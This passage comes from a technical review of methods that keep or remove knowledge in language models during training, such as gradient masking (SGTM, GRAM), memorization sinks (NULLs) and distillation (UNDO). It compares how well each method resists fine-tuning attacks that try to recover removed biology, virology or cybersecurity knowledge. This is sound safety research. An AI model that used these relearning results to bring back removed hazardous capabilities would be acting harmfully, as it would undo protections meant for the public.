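Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with the weak filter, which removes only biology articles, and the strict filter, which also removes the neighbouring sciences. At equal retain loss, SGTM had the highest forget loss, whether they measured retain loss on general topics or on subjects close to biology.

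The final models differ in how much they learned overall. The table gives the compute penalty (1 minus the compute ratio) as a percentage. A negative penalty means the model did better than the ordinary one.

| Test text | Weak filter (%) | Strict filter (%) | SGTM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (forget) | 95 | 96 | 99 |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment (retain) | 7 | 67 | 38 |
| General topics (retain) | −10 | −15 | 5 |

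SGTM's final loss on medicine, chemistry and environment was between those of the two filtered models, while its biology loss was higher than both. Shilov and colleagues see this as a sign of robustness to label noise. The model learned from articles that the strict filter removes, but picked up less biology from them than the weakly filtered model did. Still, a penalty of 38 per cent is large for a developer who wants to keep the model good at medicine, and the weak filter's penalty was only 7 per cent.

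The paper reports SGTM's penalty on general topics as 5 per cent in the main results and in the appendix that derives it, but as 6 per cent later in the same appendix. The difference is probably due to rounding or a mistake. The penalty measures how much less the model learned, although the later paragraph describes it as the extra computation that masking requires.

The 5 per cent figure is relative to an unfiltered model, which has the biology capability the developer wants to avoid. SGTM's loss on general topics corresponds to about 14 per cent less compute than the weakly filtered model's (0.95 / 1.10 ≈ 0.86), and about 17 per cent less than the strictly filtered model's. The training records are consistent with these estimates. The weakly filtered model had nearly reached SGTM's final loss on general text after 8,500 of its 9,689 training steps, and the strictly filtered one after 8,000.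 The filtered models had trained on extra general text.

SGTM's 99 per cent penalty on biology is less certain than the other figures because it lies beyond the range of the fitted curve. The smallest ordinary model used to fit the curve had about 1.8 per cent of the largest one's compute, and a 99 per cent penalty corresponds to 1 per cent.

SGTM's high loss on biology may also reflect more than forgetting. A model trained with the strict filter, which removes articles on biology and neighbouring topics, had a penalty of 96 per cent. SGTM predicted biology even worse, although it had trained on all of those articles. The strictly filtered model isn't a perfect reference, since some biology remains in articles on other topics. But it saw so little biology that SGTM's higher loss suggests the deletion also did some damage unrelated to missing knowledge.

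The main pattern also held outside biology. Shilov and colleagues made military history and warfare the forget set, with history, biography and transport as the related subjects. SGTM again forgot more than either filter at equal retain loss, and again finished with a higher retain loss.

### How quickly biology comes back

To test for suppression, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of each model on text that was half biology. They measured how much biology text each model needed before its forget loss fell to that of the ordinary model. Each step used about 260,000 biology tokens.

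| Model | Steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model after RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM therefore resisted relearning seven times as long as RMU, but it needed only 8 per cent more biology text to relearn than the weakly filtered model and the same amount as the strictly filtered one. For scale, 92 million tokens is about two thirds of the biology text in the corpus.

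Matching the filtered models is still a good result, because SGTM trained on all the biology articles and they trained on none. This match is much better evidence of removal than the high forget loss.

General damage can't account for most of SGTM's resistance, although a worse model could take longer to learn anything. Shilov and colleagues tested this by repeating the fine-tuning with the unfinished filtered models from steps 8,500 and 8,000, whose loss on general text was close to SGTM's. SGTM took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered model, and its biology loss stayed above that of the strictly filtered one for roughly the first 100 steps.

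The check also revealed a weakness. SGTM's biology loss at first fell faster than that of the weakly filtered model, which was trained without the biology articles, and then the two losses followed the same path. Shilov and colleagues conclude that the method erased some of the biology only superficially, though most of it was hard to recover. This fits the suspicion that part of SGTM's very high forget loss was damage that brief training can repair.

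### From small models to real dangers

Shilov and colleagues present their results as a proof of concept. Their models are far smaller than commercial ones and don't use the mixture-of-experts design. Their experiments also use Spanish and general biology as proxies for dangerous knowledge. Roland and colleagues have since tested GRAM, a related method, on models with up to 5 billion parameters.

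Biology also made up almost 4 per cent of the Wikipedia text, which is probably a larger share than dangerous material makes up of a real corpus. A rarer forget set could reduce the loss in retained performance, as it did for ERA. But it would give the forget parameters fewer labelled examples from which to learn the features that absorption needs. None of these experiments tests which effect is stronger.

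Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to share filtering's weakness against prompts that supply the missing information. They suggest using it alongside other safeguards.

### What the model knew before the deletion

In principle, one training run could produce both a knowledgeable model that keeps the forget parameters, for trusted users such as medical researchers, and a safer model without them for everyone else. With the main experiment's settings, however, the model was already bad at biology before the deletion. Its compute penalty on biology was 85 per cent, because only one attention head and 64 neurons per layer could learn from the biology articles.

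A good part of SGTM's apparent forgetting is therefore knowledge that the model never acquired. The compute ratio fell from 1 to 0.15 because the model learned biology poorly, and from 0.15 to about 0.01 because of the deletion. The power law that converts loss to compute makes log loss linear in the log of this ratio, so roughly two fifths of the total rise in log loss (ln 0.15 / ln 0.01 ≈ 0.41) came before the deletion. This doesn't matter to a developer who wants only the safe model, but it makes the trusted version nearly useless for biology.

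Looser masking improved performance before the deletion. In one variant, Shilov and colleagues reserved 256 neurons per layer and let labelled biology text update the shared weights leading out of the MLP neurons and the shared embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors. The penalty on biology fell to 30 per cent. Performance on the other subjects was close to that of ordinary training, with a penalty of 3 per cent on related subjects and a gain of 1 per cent on general ones.

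After the deletion, the penalty on biology was 88 per cent, meaning that the remaining model performed as well on biology as a model given 12 per cent of ordinary training. The equivalent figure was about 5 per cent for the filtered models and 1 per cent for SGTM with full masking. The safe version retained more biology because it kept the shared weights that had improved the trusted version's performance on the subject.

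## Separate modules for each domain, source or cluster

With SGTM, the settings that made the trusted version better at biology also left more biology knowledge in the safe version. A developer might want both versions to be good, and might have several subjects to restrict.

Modular designs give each group of texts its own part of the network, but they differ in what the developer must know about the data before training. Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) require the domain of a text, such as virology. Natively unlearnable models require only its source, such as the title of a Wikipedia article. Clustered gradient routing groups the texts automatically and requires no forget labels until someone asks for a deletion.

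### What GRAM updates on each batch

Roland and colleagues published GRAM in July 2026. Each layer of the network has a large core MLP, which is always on, and a small auxiliary MLP for each restricted domain. The layer adds up the outputs of the modules that are on:

$$h_{\text{out}}=E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}})+\sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where E_i is the module for domain i, and m_i is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. During training, the label of the text decides which modules can be on. Afterwards the developer decides.

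The model trains on batches, or small groups of texts, and GRAM treats them differently depending on their label:

- On a batch of virology, the core and the virology module predict the text together. The module always learns from the batch. The core, which here means all the shared parameters, learns from it only with a certain probability, called the auxiliary spread.
- On a batch of general text, the core always learns. With another probability, called the core robustness, one randomly chosen module is also on and learns from the batch too.

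The auxiliary spread trades isolation against performance. Roland and colleagues measured this on children's stories, with a few topics as the restricted domains. The table gives compute ratios, where 1 matches a model trained normally on everything:

| Test text | Core never learns from restricted topics | Core always learns from them |
|---|---|---|
| General stories | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Restricted topics, module on | 0.88 | 1.04 |
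| Restricted topics, module off | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Restricted topics, module off, after fine-tuning | 0.78 | 0.97 |

If the core learns from every restricted batch, the whole model improves, but brief fine-tuning then restores almost all of the capability that switching off the module had removed.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary for general readers, describes the strict version, in which the general-purpose weights stay frozen while the model trains on virology data. The experiments used a looser version, with an auxiliary spread of 0.3 for the main story experiment and 0.5 for the scientific text, so the general-purpose weights learned from up to half of the restricted batches.

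The core robustness setting prepares the core to work with or without the modules. At 0, the ratio on general stories was 0.98 with every module off but 0.87 with one on, because the modules had not been trained on general text. At 1, the core depended on having a module on, and the ratio fell to 0.79 without one. Between 0.4 and 0.8, the ratio was about 0.93 with or without a module.

### One model in place of five

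The main story experiment used a model with 26 million parameters and 2 million stories on 48 topics, four of which were restricted. To cover the cases that Roland and colleagues compared, filtering required five separate models, one trained on the general stories alone and four trained on the general stories plus one restricted topic each.

A single GRAM model came close to all five. On the deadline stories, its ratio with the module off was 0.61, compared with 0.65 for filtering. On general stories, it was 0.94, compared with 0.96 for filtering.

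They also tested two methods that start from a finished model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, starts from a filtered model, freezes it, and trains a small set of added matrices, called an adapter, for each restricted domain. MaxEnt is a post-hoc method that starts from a model trained on everything and makes its predictions on forget text as uncertain as possible. The averages over all five configurations were:

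| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Forgotten topics | Forgotten topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM and filtering differed by less than the margins of error on the forgotten topics. LoRA had the lowest ratios on those topics, but it was also much worse on general stories, so some of its apparent forgetting is general weakness. A little of GRAM's may be too, because its core had 1,856 neurons per layer, compared with 2,048 in the filtered models. DEMix, which has no shared core, reached only 0.25 on general stories because each of its modules had to learn the language separately.

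The writing samples are consistent with the quantitative results. Given an opening in which a boy called Samuel wakes to a strange whirring noise, GRAM generated a story about a glowing alien when the alien module was on, and one in which Samuel saw tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

Adding more modules weakened the separation a little. Roland and colleagues raised the number of restricted topics from 4 to 20 while keeping their combined share of the training text at a fifth. The ratio on general stories remained near 0.88. The ratio on forgotten topics rose modestly, staying between about 0.65 and 0.74, as each module had less text to learn from.

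### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The next experiment was more realistic. Roland and colleagues trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens from each of four restricted domains. These were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. The general data included papers on other subjects in the same format, so that the score on virology papers would measure knowledge of virology rather than familiarity with the format.

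When every label was correct, GRAM, LoRA and filtering had roughly equal ratios on general text, retained domains and forgotten domains, but filtering took five times as much training compute.

To test whether the forgotten knowledge was only suppressed, the researchers fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from each forgotten domain, for up to 200 passes. This undid most of MaxEnt's forgetting but had much less effect on GRAM, LoRA and the filtered models. The attack is far smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues ran against their filtered models, which used 305 million tokens. Roland and colleagues expect that a bigger attack would partly succeed even against filtering.

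LoRA's success here is unsurprising because deleting its adapters restores the filtered model it started from. With perfect labels, it therefore forgets exactly as well as filtering. It also uses no more training compute than GRAM. When Roland and colleagues built GRAM out of LoRA-style matrices, or replaced LoRA's matrices with small MLPs, the results depended on the training procedure rather than the type of module.

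One advantage of GRAM is that its modules work together. With all four on, the model was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, although it had never trained with all of them on. By contrast, switching on several LoRA adapters at once made the model worse in every category. One GRAM training run can therefore cover every combination of the four domains, as Nardo had suggested. The developer can also turn a module partly on. As the weight on the module's output rose from 0 to 1, performance on its domain improved smoothly and general performance stayed level.

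### Results at larger sizes

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They increased the training data in proportion and kept restricted text at 1 per cent of the amount of general text. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size. The ratio on forgotten domains fell with all three methods as the models grew.

This is probably because a small model mostly learns grammar and common words, which it can pick up from any text. A larger model also learns what is specific to virology, but only if its training data includes the virology papers.

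The ratio compares each model with a normal one of the same size, so it can fall while the model's knowledge grows. Roland and colleagues point out that the bigger models were still better at the forgotten domains in absolute terms. The largest normal model used about 10,000 times as much training compute as the smallest, so even a hundredth of that compute would be 100 times what the smallest model used. If a certain absolute level of skill is dangerous, larger models could exceed it even as the ratio falls.

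Resistance to fine-tuning also appeared to improve with model size, but the attack used the same half a million tokens at every size. By the paper's token counts, that amounted to about 22 per cent of the virology papers in the smallest model's training data and 0.2 per cent of those in the largest model's. The trend shows that a fixed amount of virology text helps an attacker less against a larger model, but not what would happen if the attacker's supply grew too.

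GRAM's unexpectedly good result on the retained domain at 5 billion parameters, shown on the chart, needs discounting. Roland and colleagues attribute it to a change in how they combined gradients from different kinds of text. The old procedure weakened what the modules learned, so they compensated by sampling the restricted text three or four times as often. At 5 billion parameters they fixed the procedure but kept the extra sampling. In a check at 200 million parameters, the fix alone raised the ratio on retained domains from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the ratio on forgotten ones almost unchanged (0.70 and 0.69). The results at the two largest sizes also come from a single run each.

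### Training GRAM with half the labels

The more important advantage over LoRA appeared when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data, both general and restricted, and trained models with 400 million parameters. At that size, each restricted domain had about 10 million labelled tokens and 10 million unlabelled ones.

Filtering and LoRA treated unlabelled text as general text, so both trained on the unlabelled virology in the ordinary way. On an unlabelled batch, GRAM turned on every module and trained them all along with the core. No mask protected the core, and the network received no signal about which module a text belonged to.

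GRAM also needed a smaller core and smaller modules to perform well here. Each module shrank from about 10 per cent of the size of a normal MLP to 1.25 per cent, and the core shrank to 95 per cent, so together they were as large as one normal MLP. This may be because half of the general text now passed through all the modules at once, and large modules might have ended up doing too much of the general processing.

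With every module off, GRAM's ratio on the restricted domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. The margins of error were about 0.01, over three runs each.

A filter that misses half of the forget data achieves little, as its score of 0.85 shows. LoRA has the same score because the model under its adapters is that half-filtered model.

Little of GRAM's advantage comes from damage to the model's general performance. On general text, GRAM's ratio was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for the half-filtered model. GRAM did better than filtering with perfect labels, which reached only 0.92, probably because training on papers about the restricted subjects helps a model a little with other papers.

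However, the compute ratio uses the raw loss, without Shilov and colleagues' logit-bias correction, so the ratio may be low partly because deleting the modules made virology words less likely in general. The gap between 0.60 and 0.85 is based on loss before fine-tuning, so a relearning test is still needed to show how much of it is due to removal. GRAM's good resistance when all the data was labelled is encouraging, but the modules in those experiments were also eight times larger relative to the MLP.

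Roland and colleagues attribute the result to absorption. They found that modules unrelated to a text learned far less from it than the relevant module did, but they say nobody has directly investigated whether absorption explains the advantage. Repetition may also have helped, because GRAM sampled the labelled restricted text three or four times as often as its share of the data, which would make the modules specialise sooner. A filter can't use that text at all. Running GRAM without the extra sampling would show how much the repetition contributes.

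### Missing labels and wrong labels

GRAM's rule for unlabelled text doesn't help with a virology paper mislabelled as general. With a core robustness of 0.2 and four modules, the virology module would be on for only 5 per cent of such batches. In the other 95 per cent, the core would have to learn to predict the paper without that module, much as a filtered model does. A developer who uses a classifier should therefore label a text as general only when the classifier is very confident, and leave doubtful texts unlabelled. SGTM has the same weakness in its labelled retain stream.

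The missing labels were also a random half, which is easier to handle than a systematic gap. A real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text, such as forum posts that discuss viruses in everyday language. A virology module trained on journal articles might not help much in predicting those posts, so the core would have to learn them. Roland and colleagues leave open how modular training behaves when label errors are not random.

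Even their fully labelled data probably contained errors of this kind. The general data included 13.4 billion tokens of educational web pages, all labelled as general, and some of those pages must explain how viruses work. These errors would affect GRAM, LoRA and filtering alike, so they don't distort the comparison. But the experiment removed only what the virology papers add to a model, and any virology learned from web pages stayed in the core.

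### Sinks for repeated passages

With GRAM, the developer must also decide before training which subjects to restrict. If a model kept every source separable, the developer could decide later. This idea grew out of work on memorization, where a model learns to reproduce a passage word for word because it appears many times in the training data. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) looked for a way to confine such passages to neurons that a developer could delete.

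They first tried strict gradient masking, modelled on the method of Cloud and colleagues. Repeated passages updated only one set of MLP neurons, the memorization neurons, and all other text updated the rest. This made the model worse overall because most of its neurons learned nothing from the repeated passages. Deleting the memorization neurons also did more harm the longer the model had trained, because the other neurons had learned with them present and relied on them. ERA suffered similar damage, although its masks were less strict. GRAM limits this reliance by running most general text without the modules.

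The memorization sinks method divides the neurons in each layer into shared neurons, which are on for all text, and a pool of sinks. An identifier for each passage determines which sinks are on, so the same ones come on whenever the passage appears again. There is no gradient mask, so all the neurons that are on learn from the passage.

The separation arises because the shared neurons are overwritten more often than the sinks. When the model trains on a passage, both the shared neurons and the passage's sinks learn some of its wording. The shared neurons then update on every other text, which gradually erases that wording. The sinks update on only some of the other texts, so they keep more of it. The next time the passage appears, the sinks already predict much of it, so the shared neurons have little error left to correct. Patterns such as grammar stay in the shared neurons because many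 texts reinforce them.

Ghosal and colleagues trained models on children's stories, showing them 20,000 stories once and another 100 stories 128 times each. A normal model learned the repeated stories almost perfectly. When a model was trained with sinks and the sinks were then removed, its loss on those stories rose to about two thirds of that of a model that had not memorized them. They also trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on a mixture of web text and stories. Removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories, while the models kept the general benefit of the repetition. In both tests, a good deal of memorized text remained in the shared neurons.

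The method tolerates some errors in the identifiers. When the same story had the wrong identifier 10 per cent of the time, the sinks still worked, but at 50 per cent they isolated the memorized text much less well. If a passage appears under many identifiers, the shared neurons learn it as they would learn something that many texts have in common.

### A sink for every Wikipedia article

In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (NULLs), Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) extended the idea from repeated passages to sources. A source can be a document, a publisher or a cluster of related documents. Its identifier seeds a random number generator, which picks the source's sinks. The developer doesn't need to label what the source contains.

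They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia and treated each of its roughly 6 million articles as a separate source. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 sinks, and each article used 100 of the sinks. Each sink is therefore shared by about 75,000 articles, but two articles have only 1.25 sinks per layer in common on average, whether or not they are related.

To make the model forget an article, the developer stops it from using that article's sinks. When answering a question, the model normally switches on the sinks of the source whose text is most similar to the prompt. In the tests of forgetting, it switched on the sinks of the next most similar source instead.

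The researchers turned sentences from the articles into questions with a missing word or phrase. They scored the answers with a truth ratio, as in TOFU, and counted a fact as known if the right answer was more probable than the average wrong answer. With an article's sinks off, most facts found only in that article no longer counted as known, while facts found in several articles were hardly affected.

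With the sinks off, the model retained a few facts found only in the forgotten article. A model retrained without the article could also answer questions about them, so it must be possible to infer them from other articles. On all three kinds of fact, the model with the sinks off closely matched the retrained one. NPO and gradient ascent damaged facts from related articles about as fast as they removed the target. Changing how the model trains avoids most of the problem of entangled knowledge here.

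NULLs also matched an ordinary model of the same size on four general benchmarks, with an average score of 56.0 per cent against 55.5. But the Wikipedia model was trained on every article seven times. The explanation for sinks depends on sources being repeated, which happens much less in the pretraining of a large model. It is unclear how cleanly the sources would separate with less repetition.

### Removing the Harry Potter books

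In a second test, with a larger source, Ghosal and colleagues trained another 1-billion-parameter model on 3.8 billion tokens of web text and the seven *Harry Potter* books. They grouped the web text into 5,000 clusters by meaning and treated the books as one more cluster. For comparison, they trained a model on the web text alone.

With the books' sinks off, the model matched the comparison model in its loss on the books and its answers to 200 questions about them. It also resisted two attacks about as well. In a search for prompts that would make the models reproduce passages from the books, the prompts had to be about as long for both. When both models were fine-tuned on some of the text from the books, their loss on the rest fell at about the same rate. An ordinary model unlearned with NPO lost its protection within 10 steps.

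This is good evidence that turning off the sinks leaves little knowledge of the books in the shared neurons. But the sinks' weights remain, and an attacker who has them could switch the right sinks back on instead of retraining. A developer would have to permanently set those sinks to zero before releasing the weights.

Zeroing one cluster's sinks is tolerable, but zeroing those of many small sources is not, because sources share sinks. In the Wikipedia model, each permanent deletion would remove 1.25 per cent of the remaining sinks. After about 55 articles, half of the pool would be gone, including half of the sinks of every other article. NULLs can forget an almost unlimited number of articles only while the developer controls which sinks are on.

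### Clusters instead of labels

*Learn to be Unlearned*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, combines clusters with gradient routing. The method groups the training data into clusters by meaning, without labels, and divides the model's parameters into separate blocks. A small router then learns which block should receive most of the gradient from each cluster. All the parameters take part in every prediction, as in ERA, and only the updates are separate.

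*Learn to be Unlearned* (2026) unlearns an example by applying an existing post-hoc method to the block that holds the example's cluster, leaving the other blocks unchanged. Nobody has to know during training what the model will later need to forget.

The paper reports that on TOFU and MUSE, models stayed more useful after unlearning than with existing methods, while forgetting and the remaining privacy risk were about the same. This agrees with Wybitul and colleagues' finding that models with better-separated knowledge suffer less damage when they forget. But the last step is post-hoc unlearning, which often suppresses knowledge without removing it. Confining the update to one block doesn't change that, and the model may have stored some of the same knowledge in other blocks. The method therefore seems more useful for protecting retained knowledge than for making a dangerous capability hard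 to recover.

### When the knowledge is spread over many sources

Switching off one source in NULLs keeps whatever the model also learned from other sources. This suits a removal request from a publisher or a private person, but not the removal of virology. The basic facts of virology appear in thousands of documents, so the shared neurons learn them. Switching off the sinks of every virology article would remove the rare details but could leave most of the basics in place.

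GRAM's results suggest how much a shared core can learn when nothing limits its updates. When the core learned from every restricted story, the ratio with the module off was 0.89, halfway between 0.78 for filtering and 1 for a normal model. The shared neurons in NULLs also learn from every text. NULLs have a stronger mechanism for keeping knowledge out of those neurons, and it worked for the *Harry Potter* books, but most of the content of those books is specific to them. The mechanism may work less well for virology, because facts about virology also appear in texts about medicine, farming and history.

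Missed documents are a problem for NULLs too. The developer finds the virology articles at removal time instead of before training, so a better classifier or a new concern can lead to a new deletion without another training run. But NULLs are designed to keep each article's knowledge separate, and even related articles get unrelated sinks. Switching off the sinks of the articles the developer found therefore leaves those of the missed articles on. GRAM's virology module, by contrast, can absorb knowledge from papers that nobody labelled.

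If the sources are larger, so that all the virology papers form one cluster and share the same sinks, the developer can turn off the whole cluster without having labelled each paper. This works only if the clusters match the subject. An automatic method might group virology with the rest of medicine, or split it between human and animal diseases, and it would put a paragraph about viruses in an article on farming into the article's cluster. Ghosal and colleagues say that handling removal requests that don't match a source defined before training is an open problem.

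Clustered gradient routing has a similar difficulty. If the forget data fall into five clusters, each with its own block, the developer has to change all five blocks, which also affects whatever else they store. The more blocks a subject is spread across, the closer this comes to ordinary unlearning on the whole model.

Ghosal and colleagues removed one source at a time, so their experiments don't answer this question. A direct test would plant each fact in one, ten or a hundred sources, switch off the neurons for every source that contains it, and measure how much of it remains in the shared neurons. Switching off the neurons for only half of those sources would show what the model keeps when the developer has found only half of the forget data.

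## Distilling an unlearned model into a new one

GRAM, SGTM and NULLs work only if the developer sets them up before training. For a model that already exists, Lee and colleagues propose suppressing the capability with ordinary post-hoc unlearning and then training a new network to imitate the unlearned model.

Training one model (the student) to copy the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. At each position in a text, the teacher gives every possible next token v a probability p_T(v), and training brings the student's probabilities p_S(v) closer to these by minimising the KL divergence

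$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T\,\|\,p_S)=\sum_v p_T(v)\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}.$$

The text needs no labels, because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Developers already use distillation to turn large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run.

A student with random starting weights can learn a capability only from the teacher's outputs. If the teacher predicts virology text badly, the student should learn little virology from it, even if the knowledge is still in the teacher's weights.

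### Why copying the outputs is not enough

To isolate the effect of the starting weights, Lee and colleagues gave two students the same ideal teacher. They first trained a model with 100 million parameters on 1 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Korean, with Korean as the forget set. The teacher was a model of the same size trained only on the English. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both learned to match the teacher almost perfectly, on Korean text as well as English.

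The researchers then fine-tuned all three models on about 8 million tokens of Korean, trying ten learning rates and recording the best result at each point. The student with random starting weights relearned Korean about as slowly as the teacher, but the student that started from the bilingual model relearned it much faster. They found the same pattern in a model with 300 million parameters, where the retain set was addition and subtraction and the forget set was multiplication and division.

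A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose it multiplies its input by a and then by b, the input is 1, and the correct answer is 1. The loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.5. If unlearning has reduced b to 0 but left a at 1, the model predicts 0. One step of relearning raises the prediction to 0.5. A new model with both weights at 0.01 also predicts almost exactly 0, but it takes 11 steps to reach 0.5, because the gradient on each weight is proportional to the other weight.

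*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a later essay by the paper's lead author, argues that robust removal means rebuilding much of the network, because the same weights support many capabilities, and that there is probably no way to do this with little compute. The experiment shows only that training on outputs can leave a capability in place even when the target outputs are perfect. It doesn't rule out a method that uses little compute and changes the weights directly.

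### Distilling from an imperfect teacher

A developer who had the ideal teacher would not need to distil it, so Lee and colleagues tried teachers that a developer could make, by applying gradient difference, MaxEnt or RMU to the original model. They distilled each teacher into a randomly initialised network with the same architecture, using the original training text and the same number of steps as the original training.

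In every case the student resisted relearning better than its teacher. Some students came close to a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic. The original model correctly answered about 87 per cent of the multiplication and division questions and about 87 per cent of the addition and subtraction questions. After RMU, the teacher still got 6.8 per cent of the multiplication and division questions right, and only 62 per cent of the addition and subtraction. With MaxEnt the figures were 1.3 and 80 per cent. The student seems to need a teacher that has suppressed the capability well, although the RMU teacher was also worse at the addition and subtraction it was meant to keep.

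### Damaging the weights instead of replacing them

Starting from random weights requires about as much training as the original model did. UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, saves some of that by starting the student from a damaged copy of the teacher:

1. Apply a post-hoc unlearning method to the original model. The result is the teacher.
2. Copy the teacher, shrink all its weights and add random noise.
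3. Distil the teacher into the damaged copy until the copy reaches 95 per cent of the teacher's performance on retained data, or has gone through the training text once.

The second step sets the student's weights to

$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

where N is a set of random values like those that start a new network, α sets how much of the teacher to replace, and β scales the noise. With α at 0 the student is the teacher, and with both at 1 it is a new network.

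In the two-weight example, an α of 0.6 with no noise shrinks *a* from 1 to 0.4 and leaves *b* at 0. Relearning then takes four steps to pass 0.5, compared with one step before the damage. Distillation repairs whatever the student needs to match the teacher, but matching a prediction of 0 does not make *a* grow back.

Lee and colleagues measured robustness by how far UNDO moved the model from the unlearned teacher towards the filtered model. If P is performance on the forget set after the relearning attack, the score is

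$$\frac{P_{\text{UNDO}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}},$$

which is 0 for the teacher and 1 for the filtered model. They varied α from 0.1 to 0.8 with β fixed at 0.1. More damage gave more robustness and required more distillation. For Korean the relationship between robustness and compute was roughly linear, and about 30 per cent of the filtered model's training steps bought a score of about a half. An α of 0.2 already slowed the relearning of Korean noticeably, whereas arithmetic needed at least 0.55. The scale of the noise mattered much less than α.

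At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered model's robustness with 60 to 80 per cent of the compute. The paper bases this figure on the number of training steps, but a distillation step also runs the teacher. If the teacher is as large as the student, and the backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, each step takes a third more compute than ordinary training. The range then becomes roughly 80 to 107 per cent, so most of the saving disappears.

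The method is easier to justify for a developer who already planned to distil the model, because the only extra work is the unlearning, which took 100 steps with MaxEnt in the Korean experiment. However, companies usually distil into a smaller model, and the students tested were the same size as their teachers.

The student also inherits the teacher's drop in performance on retained data. MaxEnt barely affected English, where the loss rose from 4.94 to 4.99, but it lowered accuracy on addition and subtraction from 87.5 to 79.5 per cent. A student whose training stops at 95 per cent of the teacher's accuracy would score about 76 per cent.

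Lee and colleagues also compared UNDO with methods designed to resist relearning. One was sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights where small changes have little effect on the loss. Another was representation noising, which disturbs the model's internal representations of forget text. Both lost much of their effect as the attack grew from 40 to 500 steps, while UNDO remained nearly as resistant as filtering. Both methods use far less compute than UNDO, so a developer might still choose one against a weak attacker.

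### Hazardous knowledge in a larger model

The results were weaker on WMDP. Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, an open model that Google had trained on 2 trillion tokens. They didn't have its training data, so they distilled on 300 million tokens of web pages, Wikipedia and chat data, which is 0.015 per cent of the number Google had used.

That was too little to repair heavy damage. The original model scored 55 per cent on MMLU. After distillation, the score was 49 per cent with an α of 0.25, 37 per cent with 0.35, and 25 per cent (chance level) with 0.6. The researchers chose 0.25, with no added noise.

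UNDO still slowed relearning in both biology and cybersecurity, whether the teacher came from MaxEnt or RMU. But its MMLU scores were lower, so its trade-off between resistance to relearning and MMLU score was only about as good as the other methods'. The attacks varied the text, its format and the learning rate, and some shrank the weights by 5 per cent before fine-tuning. Representation noising was especially vulnerable to the attacks that shrank the weights, which is a reason to distrust robustness shown against only one kind of fine-tuning.

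Lee and colleagues blame the shortage of compute and data, and expect a large developer to do better. This is plausible, but would take much more distillation. With an α of 0.6, the Korean experiment needed about 35 per cent of the original training text. The same share for Gemma-2-2B would be 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times what they used.

### Where the labels come in

UNDO uses labels to unlearn the teacher, and later to check the result. The distillation itself runs on unlabelled text.

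The paper puts the labelled data at less than 0.01 per cent of the Korean text, but its listed settings for MaxEnt would allow somewhat more. Running 100 steps with four texts of up to 2,048 tokens each would use at most 0.8 million tokens of Korean, or 0.04 per cent of the 2 billion. Either figure is below 0.1 per cent, whereas in the experiments on GRAM, filtering had already lost much of its effect when half the data was labelled.

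Half of the distillation text was Korean, but it did not need to be removed because the MaxEnt teacher's predictions contained almost no information about Korean for the student to learn. The teacher's loss on Korean was 12.4, and guessing evenly among the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary gives 12.5. UNDO in effect uses the teacher as a filter, and a few hundred examples are enough to set it up because Korean is so easy to recognise.

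When there are only a few labels, however, they need to be good. The forget and retain texts that come with WMDP differ in many incidental ways, and Lee and colleagues suspect that unlearning methods trained models to separate the two sets by these differences without forgetting the subject. They had a language model rewrite both sets as questions and answers in the same format, which left fewer irrelevant differences between them.

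### If the teacher has forgotten only part of the subject

Suppose a developer trains a model to unlearn texts about influenza, but it still predicts texts about coronaviruses well. If the distillation corpus contains some coronavirus texts, the student learns to predict them by copying the teacher. Starting the student from random weights doesn't prevent this, because the knowledge is passed on through the teacher's outputs. The student might even learn more from these texts than a model trained on filtered data would, since the teacher's probabilities also indicate which other words would have fitted.

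Lee and colleagues didn't test this, and it seems that nobody has since. They sampled their labelled texts from the whole forget set, so their result with a tiny labelled fraction shows only that UNDO works when the missing labels are spread evenly, not when whole topics are unlabelled. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with fictitious authors, unlearning some facts about a person left other facts about that person largely intact, and a student would presumably learn those from the teacher.

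*LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* comes closest to testing incomplete data. Masking up to about 30 per cent of each forget example hardly affected unlearning. But part of every example remained, and the unlearned models were not distilled.

Distillation has also failed in a case where missing labels were not the cause. Lee's team unlearned stories about trees in a small model and distilled it into another small model, which was still vulnerable to relearning. The team has published few details, so it isn't clear whether the teacher still predicted some of the tree stories or the knowledge reached the student in some other way.

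### Knowledge that passes through harmless text

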